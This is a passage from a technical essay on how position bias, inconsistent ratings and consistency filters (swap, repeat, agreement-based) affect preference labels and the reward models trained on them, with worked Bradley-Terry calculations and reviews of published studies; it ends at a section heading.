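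Averaging never changes which response is ahead, but it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Suppose that response A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and b is 1. In the averaged data, the gap is 0.80 for each of those pairs and 1.67 between A and C, slightly more than the 1.60 that the two smaller gaps add up to. Cai and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores generally can't reproduce such averages exactly, but they note that the best-fitting scores may still come close.

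These results hold only if each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. *OSCAR* explains that equal totals for the two slots are not enough. If a strong model's responses always come first for one rater and second for another, the totals balance, but each rater's labels still mix quality with position. The error from a small bias then grows in proportion to b, whereas it grows with the square of b when both orders are equally likely for each pair, which is why a b of 0.2 did so little harm in the example.

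### The swap filter

A swap filter keeps a pair only if the rater chose the same response in both orders. Its effect follows in four steps:

1. The rater chooses response 1 both times with probability σ(d + b) × σ(d − b).
2. She chooses response 2 both times with probability [1 − σ(d + b)] × [1 − σ(d − b)].
3. Dividing the first probability by the second multiplies the odds from the two orders, which gives e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d).
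4. Among the kept labels, the share for response 1 is therefore σ(2d).

Cai and colleagues give the equivalent of the third step, that the average of the two log-odds is d. The position bias cancels, but the log-odds double. Adding the probabilities in the first two steps gives the share of pairs that the filter keeps:

cosh d / (cosh d + cosh b), where cosh x = (e^x + e^(−x)) / 2.

With a b of 0.2, the filter has these effects:

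| Margin d | Pairs kept | Share for response 1 before filtering | Share for response 1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 79% | 88% | 98% |

Dropping contradictory pairs makes the remaining labels more one-sided because it removes equal numbers of choices for each response. At a margin of 0.4 and a b of 0.2, the rater chooses response 1 twice on 355 of 1,000 pairs, chooses response 2 twice on 160, and contradicts herself on 485 by choosing each response once. Without those 485 pairs, response 1 is still ahead by 195 pairs, but the total falls from 1,000 to 515, so its lead grows from 19.5 percentage points to 38.

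A swap filter, which drops pairs whose preferred item changes with the presentation order, can't reverse the majority preference in a set of pairs shown in both orders. Each dropped pair has one judgment in favour of each item, so removing it doesn't change the difference between the two totals. This holds even if the two judgments aren't independent. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied such a filter to an AI model's judgments of 129,545 pairs of music clips, of which 114,694 remained for musical quality. The lead of the clips labelled A rose from 18.4 percentage points, averaged over the two orders, to 20.8, but it was between 23,800 and 23,900 pairs both before and after filtering.

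The filter also changes the mixture of pairs. If a dataset has equal numbers of pairs with margins of 0, 0.4 and 2, the pairs with a margin of 2 make up 44% of the filtered data when b is 0.2 and 52% when b is 1.8. Filtering removes position bias from the surviving choices, but the bias still affects which pairs survive, because biased raters contradict themselves most often on close pairs.

Each pair takes two judgments, so at a margin of 0.4 the developer needs about 3.9 judgments per kept label. With the same budget, she could have collected single labels on twice as many pairs. Discarding the contradictions also removes evidence about the size of large margins. At a margin of 2 with no position bias, she would need nearly four times as many swapped pairs to estimate d as precisely from the surviving labels as from all the labels.

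### Undoing the doubling

If the assumptions hold, a developer can correct the doubled log-odds by doubling the score gap in the training loss, which becomes

−log σ(2(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

The labels follow σ(2d), so a model trained with this loss learns a score gap of d. The loss doesn't restore the close pairs that the filter removed.

Some uses don't need this correction. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Doubling every gap between scores preserves that order, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring of several answers would still pick the same one. They model raters as labeling correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in quality and β is the raters' ability. On any given pair, filtered labels look as if they came from raters with twice the ability.

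The correction is too strong if raters remember their earlier choices. Suppose a rater recalls and repeats her first choice on 30% of pairs and judges the others afresh, with d at 0.4 and b at 0.2. After the swap filter, response 1 has 67% of the labels if it came first in the first showing and 63% if it came second. Independent judgments would give 69% in both cases. The repeated choices leave some of the original position bias in the filtered labels and weaken the doubling of d.

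The cancellation also fails if two people with different biases each see one order. Suppose both have a margin of 0.4, but one has a b of 0.5 and sees response 1 first, while the other has a b of −0.5 and sees it second. Each has log-odds of 0.9 of choosing response 1, so the labels on which they agree have log-odds of 1.8, instead of the 0.8 they would have if the biases cancelled. Using the same rater for both orders avoids this problem if the rater's bias stays the same.

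### The repeat filter

A repeat filter shows the same order twice and keeps the pair if the choice stays the same. When response 1 comes first both times, the odds multiply to e^(d+b) × e^(d+b), so its share of the kept labels is

σ(2(d + b)).

Keeping only the pairs that get the same label twice in the same order doubles the position bias b, in log-odds, along with the margin between the responses. For two equally good responses and a b of 0.2, the share of labels favoring the first slot rises from 55% to 60%. With a bias as strong as the split in Copilot Arena, that share rises from 86% to 97%, and the filter keeps 76% of the pairs. A swap filter, which keeps a pair only if the same response wins in both orders, would keep 24% of them, with each response winning half.

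Randomising the order of each pair before repeating it prevents this bias from consistently favouring one response, but labels for the first slot still become more common. At a margin of 0.4 and a b of 0.2, that slot's share rises from 55% to 59%. The repeat filter keeps 54% of the pairs when the better response comes first and 50% when it comes second, so the filtered data over-represents pairs in which position bias favours the better response.

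### How many coin flips survive

A rater who flips a coin matches her first choice half the time, so half of her pairs pass, whether the filter repeats or swaps the order. If a fraction f of all pairs are coin flips and the rest pass at rate a, the share of coin flips among the kept pairs is

½f / [½f + (1 − f)a].

Suppose that raters choose at random on 300 of 1,000 pairs and agree with themselves on 85% of the other 700. The filter keeps 150 of the random pairs and 595 of the others. This reduces the random share from 30% to 20% but discards a quarter of the pairs. With η at 0.7 and δ at 0.3, these figures fit the model in Liu and colleagues' *How Humans Help LLMs*, which separates careful choices from random ones.

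The filter still improves the labels in this example. If careful raters have the same chance of making their usual choice on every pair, that chance is about 92%. The share of labels that record the usual choice then rises from 79% to 89%, including coin flips that happen to match it. Requiring a third matching choice would reduce coin flips to 12% of the kept labels, but the developer would pay for 3,000 judgments and keep only about 620 pairs.

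Dropping raters works better than dropping pairs if a few people produce most of the random labels. Someone who guesses on every pair stands out after enough repeated pairs. If everyone guesses on 30% of pairs, dropping raters doesn't help because nobody stands out.

### Adding an order term

Instead of discarding labels, a developer can estimate the position bias and account for it, as Davidson and Beaver's model does for the white pieces in chess. For a reward model, the loss becomes

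−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + sb),

where s is 1 if the chosen response came first and −1 if it came second. Training estimates b along with the scores, and the developer leaves it out when she scores new responses.

This approach keeps every label, including those on close pairs, and needs no repeats, but it requires a record of the display order. Developers who store only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response can't add the term later. The extra computation is trivial. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a free package that includes an order effect as an option for ordinary rankings.

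The data must also make it possible to distinguish b from quality. Pairs shown in both orders do this, and Cai and colleagues show that a longer loop of comparisons can too. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the three log-odds for the first slot add up to 3b, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Reward-model data rarely contains such loops, since most responses appear in only one comparison. If every response had its own unrestricted score, any value of b would fit equally well. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores every response with the same network. When presentation order is random, a general preference for one slot can't be confused with a quality of the text.

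If raters' biases cancel out, a single b for the whole dataset will be close to 0, and the labels will still be pulled toward 50%. Estimating b separately for each rater solves this but requires many labels. The standard error is at least 2/√n for a rater with n labels, so the 95% margin of error is at least 0.39 with 100 labels and 0.12 with 1,000. The bias could also vary with the prompt, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) allows for this by making b a function of the context.

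*OSCAR* reports that a separate position term for each AI judge reduced the loss on unseen prompts by 14% to 23% in four datasets with 65,208 judgments in total. Some of those judges chose almost entirely by position. The benefit would be much smaller for human raters with a b of 0.2, and a position term does not correct for random guesses.

### Soft labels from both orders

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that takes the place of a definite choice. If a rater sees a pair in both orders, the developer can set y to 1 when she chooses response 1 twice, 0 when she chooses response 2 twice, and ½ when she contradicts herself. The loss is

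−y log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − y) log σ(r₂ − r₁).

A contradictory pair then pulls the two scores together. In the earlier example with 1,000 swapped pairs, the average soft label is (355 + 485/2) / 1,000, or 59.8%, compared with 69% after the swap filter. Soft labels keep all the pairs and balance the two orders exactly, but they require two judgments per pair. Their average is the same as that of single labels in random order, so strong position bias among raters pulls it toward 50% in the same way.

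Averaging the log-odds instead of the choices would recover d exactly. If 79 of 100 raters choose response 1 when it comes first and 67 of 100 choose it when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.32 and 0.71, and their average is about 1. This requires many judgments of each pair, because a single choice gives a probability of 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Language models can supply a probability with each judgment, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" Bradley-Terry model that uses these probabilities directly. Position bias is a problem for this method too, because a biased judge gives inconsistent probabilities for the two orders.

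Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and doesn't require repeated labels. Ma and colleagues used it on their filtered labels, replacing 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, to make their reward model less overconfident. It can't generally undo the doubling of the margin caused by a swap filter. At a margin of 2, it would lower the share for response 1 from 98% to 89%, close to the true 88%. At a margin of 0.4, it would lower the share only from 69% to 65%, still above the true 60%.

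### Weighting raters by reliability

Reliability weights give more influence to raters who seem to judge carefully. A simple weight is 2A − 1, where A is a rater's self-agreement. A rater who chooses at random gets a weight of 0, one who agrees with herself 68% of the time gets 0.36, and one who does so 86% of the time gets 0.72. If the last two disagree about a pair, the more consistent rater's label counts twice as much, and the two labels together imply a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69.

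A developer could also build carelessness into the loss. In Liu and colleagues' model of careful and random choices, a rater chooses response 1 with probability

ησ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − η)/2,

where η is the share of pairs that she judges carefully. For a rater with an η of 0.8, this probability never falls below 10%, however bad response 1 is. Her loss on one label therefore can't exceed −ln 0.1, or 2.3, and a single careless choice can't move the scores very far.

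Both methods keep all the labels of any rater whose estimated weight is above zero. They need enough repeats to estimate the weights, and the estimates can be rough. If a rater agrees with themselves on 80% of 50 repeats, their estimated weight is 0.6, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.82. A rater would also lose influence simply for receiving harder pairs.

Estimating a rater's reliability from agreement with other raters avoids having to show anyone the same item twice. Chew and colleagues trace this approach to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together. GLAD, a model from 2009, also estimates the difficulty of each item. These models suit tasks with a correct answer. With preference data, they can underestimate the reliability of people who consistently disagree with the majority because their tastes differ,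 and so reduce those people's influence.

Position bias can also make a rater look unreliable. Suppose a developer estimates each rater's sensitivity to quality, β, as in Sun and colleagues' formula, but leaves out the order term, b. *OSCAR* shows that on close pairs in balanced order, the estimated β equals the true β multiplied by 1 − t². A rater who picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a t of 0.8, so her estimated β is 36% of its true value. In three of the study's four datasets, including the order term changed which three AI judges had the lowest estimated sensitivity. Estimating b and β together corrects the problem but requires more labels from each rater.

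### Keeping ties

When a form lets raters call a tie, many developers drop the ties before training. Whether that distorts the remaining labels depends on why people call them. Davidson's model of 1970 adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model. Combined with Davidson and Beaver's order effect, it makes the probabilities of choosing the first response, choosing the second and calling a tie proportional to

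e^((d+b)/2), e^(−(d+b)/2) and ν,

where d is the margin in favour of the first response and ν is the rater's tendency to call ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements in model responses, uses an equivalent formula with both ties and an order effect. With ν at 0.5 and no position bias, raters call a tie on 20% of evenly matched pairs and 14% of pairs with a margin of 2.

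Under Davidson's model, dropping ties does not change the log-odds of the remaining choices, because the probability of choosing the first response divided by the probability of choosing the second is e^(d+b) for any value of ν. But dropping ties removes more close pairs than clear ones, and it loses the information ties provide about the close pairs.

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model gives a different result. In it, a rater calls a tie whenever the difference she perceives is below a threshold α. Without position bias, she chooses response 1 with probability σ(d − α) and response 2 with probability σ(−d − α). If d is 1 and α is 0.5, these probabilities are 62% and 18%, and the rest are ties. Dropping the ties raises the log-odds from 1 to 1.23, a smaller increase than the swap filter produces. *TODO* (2024), which trains language models on preferences with ties, draws on Rao and Kupper's work.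 *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) instead extends Davidson's model, to cover forms that ask raters to pick from three or more responses.

A developer can also treat the contradictions in a swap check as ties. The probabilities of choosing response 1 twice, choosing response 2 twice and giving a split result are proportional to

e^d, e^(−d) and 2 cosh b.

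This is Davidson's 1970 model, without an order effect, with a margin of 2d and ν equal to 2 cosh b. Fitting that model and halving the score gaps would recover d without the pull toward 50% that affects soft labels and without discarding any pairs. It still needs two judgments per pair and relies on those judgments being independent. It also assumes that all raters have a position bias of about the same strength, though its direction can differ. The estimate of ν is a poor measure of that strength when the bias is small, because ν rises only from 2 to 2.04 as b goes from 0 to 0.2, and random answers on pairs with a clear favourite would also raise the estimate.

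## Do order effects, inconsistent labels and filtering change the reward model?

A reward model can only learn from an error in the labels if the error correlates with something in the model's input. The input to a standard reward model is the prompt and a single response, so the model can't learn that raters favour the left side of the screen, but it can learn to give higher scores to whatever kind of text tends to appear there.

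### Position bias as noise

When each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, position bias pulls the labels toward an even split. On close pairs, this has the same effect as flipping a random share of the labels. Flipping a share s multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2s, and a position bias of b multiplies it by about 1 − t², where t = tanh(b/2). The two match when s = t²/2:

| Position bias b | Equivalent share of flipped labels on close pairs |
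|---|---|
| 0.13, the rough upper limit from HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.79, as among the wine tasters | 7% |
| 1.8, as in Copilot Arena | 26% |

The equivalent share is smaller on pairs with a clear favourite. The noise can also vary between types of pairs. If b is 1 for pairs of essays and 0 for pairs of short answers, a true margin of 0.4 appears as 0.32 between essays and 0.40 between short answers. The reward model would understate differences between essays, but with enough data it would still rank them correctly.

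### Position bias as a preference for content

Random order keeps the bias from favouring one kind of text. Suppose a developer compares a new language model with an old one and always shows the new model's response second. The two models are equally good, but raters lean toward the second slot with a b of −0.2. The new model then wins 55% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.2 in the new model's favour. The reward model's input doesn't include the slot, so it learns to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as more headings. If the new model fills the second slot in only 75% of pairs, the gap is still about 0.1.

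Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't shrink this gap. A language model trained against these scores may add headings that no rater wanted. In HelpSteer2-Preference, stronger models may have filled the second slot more often. If raters also favoured that slot, the labels exaggerate how much better the stronger models were.

### Models that read both responses together

Some reward models read two responses at once and choose between them, so they can learn to choose based on position. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on benchmark pairs in the original order and again with every pair reversed. On a test of instruction following, RRM-7B picked the correct response 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. Its accuracy changed by an average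 of 22 percentage points across six benchmarks.

These results show that response order can substantially affect a pairwise reward model, while it makes no difference to one that scores each response alone. They don't show that the bias came from human raters, because a language model may favour one slot before preference training.

Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of responses while training their model, Rubric-ARM, and its accuracy varied with order by only 1.3 points on average. They credit the shuffling with much of this stability. However, Rubric-ARM differs from RRM-7B in other ways too. For example, it generates a list of criteria before comparing the responses. The accuracy of an earlier model that also uses written criteria varied by 2.5 points. Training Rubric-ARM with and without shuffling would be a better test of the effect of shuffling.

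Wang and colleagues took a similar approach when they trained a pairwise model on HelpSteer2-Preference. They added a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the label changed to match, so the winning response appeared once in each slot. The full model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version without the copies scored 86.8. The copies stop the model from using position as a clue, but they can't correct a rater's biased choice. If a rater chose a response because it came second, the original pair and its copy both still record that response as the winner.

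### How much noise a reward model tolerates

Wu measured the effect of label noise by randomly flipping labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. It contains 160,800 training pairs of chatbot conversations, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), for one pass through the data with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. At each noise level, Wu trained five DeBERTa models and three Gemma models with different random seeds.

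The test used 8,552 further pairs with their original labels. Accuracy was the share of these pairs on which the model gave the higher score to the response the human had chosen. The reward margin was the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less, as the DeBERTa results show:

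| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Correlation between score and response length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

At 50%, the labels contain no information and accuracy falls to chance.

Random flips should produce this difference between the two measures. If 90% of labels favour a response and one label in five is then flipped, 74% still favour it. The majority stays the same, so a model with unlimited data would rank the pair as before, but the score gap that fits the labels falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. If s is the share of labels flipped, small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2s and large gaps shrink more, so a model that fits the labels exactly must lose at least half its margin by the time 25% of them are flipped. Gemma's 32.6% is above that limit, so its scores probably didn't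 fit the labels exactly. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings.

Accuracy can hide changes on individual pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 11.3% of test pairs, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may not come from the flipped labels, because retraining on clean labels with another random seed would also change some predictions.

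Halving every score doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can affect reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty. A developer can compensate by halving the penalty, but that won't restore rankings that noise has changed.

Noise also made the scores depend more on response length, at least up to 30% wrong labels. In the main text, Wu compares a correlation of 0.16 for clean labels with 0.39 for labels that were half wrong, but the first is an ordinary correlation and the second is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 at 50% because the scores barely varied. The rank correlation still shows that a model trained on pure noise tended to score longer responses higher.

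A developer who has a clean model for comparison can detect the damage more easily. In Wu's experiments, comparing the two models' predictions pair by pair detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption every time. But developers rarely have a clean model. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which a scoring bug went unnoticed for months. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

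### Picking the best of 64

Wu also tested whether noisy reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from sets of 1 to 64, a procedure called best-of-N. Wu then scored the chosen answers with the clean reward model, which was trained on unflipped labels. Choosing with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew. With 50% of labels flipped, choosing with the reward model was no better than choosing at random.

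The test measures agreement with the clean reward model, which was trained on noisy human labels. A person might sometimes prefer an answer that the clean model ranks lower. The clean model also has an advantage because the test uses it as the standard.

Every noisy reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as N increased, including those trained with half their labels wrong. Any scoring method would produce this rise, which Wu calls an illusion of improvement, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A developer therefore needs a separate judge, preferably a person, to find out whether the chosen answers are better.

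### Flipping easy and hard pairs

In another experiment, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, selected by margin. Most of the signal survived when the flipped pairs were those with the highest margins (the "easy" ones), but almost none did when they were those with the lowest. After the low-margin flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels, compared with 23% after the easy flips and 20% after flipping 30% at random.

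Wu's explanation is that close pairs account for a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry loss. Reversing every label on a close pair might change the share of people preferring one response from 55% to 45%, but on a clear pair it might change from 95% to 5%, which should do far more damage. A wrong label on a clear pair also changes the scores more, because the model gave that choice a low probability. The result may depend on how Wu calculated the margins, and it needs replication before developers use it to decide which labels to check.

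Even if the result holds, Wu's procedure doesn't match how people make mistakes. It reversed every label on the hard pairs, whereas a rater who sees little difference between two responses picks each about half the time. Random flips are also unrealistic, because they affect clear pairs as often as close ones. A person's inconsistent choices also show how strong her preference is, so the Bradley-Terry model doesn't treat them as corrupted labels.

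For the same reasons, Wu's 16.3% is not comparable to the rate at which raters contradict themselves. HH-RLHF already contained human inconsistency before Wu flipped any labels. Wu estimates this noise at 10–15%, based on about 63% agreement between researchers and raters. If both groups were equally reliable and shared the same usual choices, 63% agreement would imply that about 25% of labels went against the usual choice.

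The experiments are a better guide to randomised position bias, which does behave like random flips on close pairs. A bias of b = 0.2 is equivalent to flipping 0.5% of the labels on those pairs, and Wu found only a small loss of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped. A bias as strong as Copilot Arena's would be equivalent to flipping 26%, enough to shrink the margin substantially in both of Wu's models.

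### What the filter in HelpSteer2-Preference removed

Developers often remove uncertain labels before they train a reward model. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected grades from three to five raters for most pairs and kept the three most similar grades. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three grades were more than two points apart, for example −1, 2 and 3. They also dropped the 22% whose average grade rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs. Weighted kappa between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first cut and to 0.878 after the second.

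Part of this rise is circular, because the filter selects for agreement and kappa then measures agreement on what is left. Suppose three raters flip coins on 1,000 pairs. Any two agree half the time, so kappa is about 0. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, about 250 remain and kappa is 1, although the labels still contain no information. Keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair also inflates agreement. If five raters split three to two between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better", the three most similar grades are identical, and the pair looks unanimous.

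Requiring raters to agree also makes the labels more one-sided, much as a swap filter doubles the log-odds. If three raters have the same margin, keeping only unanimous votes triples the log-odds, so a response that 60% of raters prefer would win 77% of the unanimous votes.

The excluded pairs may still have contained useful information. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The best reward model trained on the filtered data scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October 2024. The filter therefore left enough good data to train a strong model, but we can't tell from this score or the rise in kappa whether the excluded pairs would have made the model better or worse.

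### High agreement in control tasks

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made that kind of comparison with simulated robots. They asked people to compare pairs of videos of a two-legged figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. People could call a tie or say they couldn't tell.

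After the first round, the researchers trained a reward model on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 random pairs. The figure then practised with each reward model. In the results below, 1.0 means that it did as well as one that had learned from the task's true reward:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
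| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs worked better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, but the difference for running was within one standard deviation. Low-agreement pairs were worst on every task. The comparison understates the difference between high- and low-agreement pairs, because only 173 pairs had usable labels and 27 of them belonged to both groups.

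Agreement was also a poor guide to progress during training. Over ten rounds of feedback, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. But by the end, figures trained on human labels did worse than those trained on computer-generated labels based on the true reward. In the first round, when people agreed least, the human labels had produced better results. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped, because the computer-generated labels had no ties and recorded every tiny difference as a definite preference.

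This evidence is about agreement between people, so a filter based on each person's agreement with themselves might have a different effect. Learning from 100 pairs of videos of a flailing figure is also very different from training a language reward model on thousands of texts.

### High agreement in summaries

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) also found support for mixing easy and hard pairs. It used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters split evenly on one pair, 11 to 11, while on another all 22 votes went to the same summary. The researchers trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a range of agreement and one chosen at random.

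The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement predicted people's choices best, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs did worst. When the researchers used each reward model to train a small summarising model, the one trained on the range again gave the best results, measured by how many words and phrases the summaries shared with reference summaries. One reason may be that the test pairs were a random sample, so they resembled the pairs with a range of agreement more closely than the high-agreement pairs.

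The filter also changed which qualities the reward model rewarded. On a separate set of news summaries that experts had graded, these were the rank correlations between the reward models' scores and the experts' grades:

| Quality | High agreement | Range of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Factual consistency with the article | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.67 | 0.64 |

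High-agreement pairs were therefore much better for teaching factual consistency, perhaps because raters agree more readily that a summary is wrong than that it is badly organised. Gooding and Mansoor warn that high-agreement pairs may teach superficial characteristics, but factual consistency is not superficial. A developer most concerned with factual errors might reasonably prefer the filtered set.

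### Dropping close pairs by score

The best evidence for filtering comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used its scores to measure the gap between the two responses in every training pair. They then dropped the pairs with the smallest gaps, trained a new reward model on the rest and used it to train a language model. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random subsets of the same size.

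The researchers argue that a single label treats a response that 60% of people would prefer as if 100% would prefer it. The error is smaller when 95% would prefer it. Collecting enough labels to estimate the true share would be expensive. They calculated that estimating a share between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the share and the required confidence.

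GPT-4 judged how often the language models' answers beat the responses that people had chosen in HH-RLHF:

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share of pairs in best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points. Lin and colleagues picked the best filtered and random subsets after seeing the results, which favours both over the full data. However, filtered subsets also beat random ones at almost every size. Dropping too many pairs reduced the benefit. They consider keeping 50% to 60% of the data the best trade-off and think that smaller subsets teach the reward model an oversimplified preference.

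It is less clear that the reward model itself improved. Its accuracy on test pairs was about the same with and without filtering, but its "calibrated accuracy", the average probability it gave to the human's choice, rose. This average can rise just because a model becomes more confident. If a model is right on 65% of pairs and its scores for the two responses always differ by 1, its calibrated accuracy is 57%. Doubling those differences raises it to 61% without changing which response the model prefers in any pair.

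The filtered reward models' greater confidence could also explain some of the higher win rates. Larger score gaps weaken the penalty for moving away from the original language model, relative to the reward. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores before reinforcement learning, the filtered reward models may have helped partly by moving the language models further from the original. Training with the unfiltered reward model and a weaker penalty, then comparing the win rates, could test this.

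Judgments do seem to be unstable on the pairs that Lin and colleagues dropped. GPT-4 compared 512 training pairs 12 times each. It gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with less than 40% in the fifth with the smallest gaps. When the researchers trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps, accuracy on the test set fell below 50%. This makes Wu's result for hard pairs more puzzling, since both studies used HH-RLHF. If a reward model learns so little from labels on close pairs, reversing them shouldn't destroy the signal.

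The three studies of filtering agree that the least certain pairs make poor training data by themselves. They disagree about whether to remove them:

| Study | How the researchers identified clear pairs | Effect of training on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Agreement among 50 people | Worse than random on two tasks, similar on one |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Agreement among people | Worse than a range of agreement on most measures |
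| Lin and colleagues | A reward model's score gap | Better than random for three language models |

The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues had about 120,000 pairs for the reward model and could drop half and still have many moderately close ones. Gooding and Mansoor's high-agreement set contained only 2,000 pairs from the top of the range, and Metcalf and colleagues trained on 100. The outcome measures also differed, and GPT-4 may have favored the same obvious qualities that large score gaps reflect.

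### Filtering by agreement with a model or by attentiveness

Larger projects use "consistency" differently, to mean that a label agrees with the judgments of AI models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) filtered tens of millions of preference pairs this way. It kept a label if the best current reward model gave the labelled choice a probability above 50%. Otherwise, a language model judged the pair again. In a further step, it kept unverified pairs only if the label agreed with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and at least one other AI judgment. About 5 million pairs passed this step without needing new labels.

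Filtering out labels that disagree with the reward model can remove careless labels with little effort, but it also removes labels from people who firmly prefer answers the model scores lower. A rater who always prefers the shorter answer would be perfectly self-consistent, but their labels could still be removed whenever the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering by how attentive each user seems. Users compare responses from a stronger and a weaker language model, and someone who chooses the stronger model more often than chance would predict is probably paying attention. This avoids repeated pairs but has the same problem, because someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would seem inattentive. Neither method tests whether a person would make the same choice again.

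### Has anyone tested a self-agreement filter?

No published study appears to have filtered human comparisons of responses by each rater's self-agreement and then measured the resulting reward model. In April 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues called it an "open empirical question" how filtering or weighting by their inconsistency measures would affect reward models.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the data. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but if the two halves rated similar numbers of prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The scale might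 also contribute to the link between consistency and harm scores, since a rater who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary.

A reward model trained on the filtered scores would presumably treat more prompts as harmful. That would be an improvement if the consistent raters were better judges, and not just stricter ones.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to using self-agreement to select response comparisons. After the repeat test, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" choices. This removed all the slight preferences, including many that the same person would have repeated, and kept strong preferences that the person might have reversed. We can't tell from the model's accuracy on the strong preferences how well it would have handled the slight ones.

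A direct test would compare four reward models. Three would be trained on the same swapped pairs, one using every first label, another using only the labels that survived the swap check, and the third using a random subset of the same size as the filtered set. Because each surviving label requires at least two judgments, the fourth should use single labels on twice as many pairs. All four would need to be tested on new labels that include close pairs, since testing only on consistent choices would favour the filtered model.

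## Are the labels that survive a consistency filter stable judgments or only confident ones?

A consistency filter keeps a label when the rater makes the same choice twice. She may have a settled view, which she would give again next month or in answer to a differently worded question, or one response may just have looked much better to her at the time. Developers usually want the settled view, because a model trained on her labels will be used long after she gives them.

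### Two readings of a repeated choice

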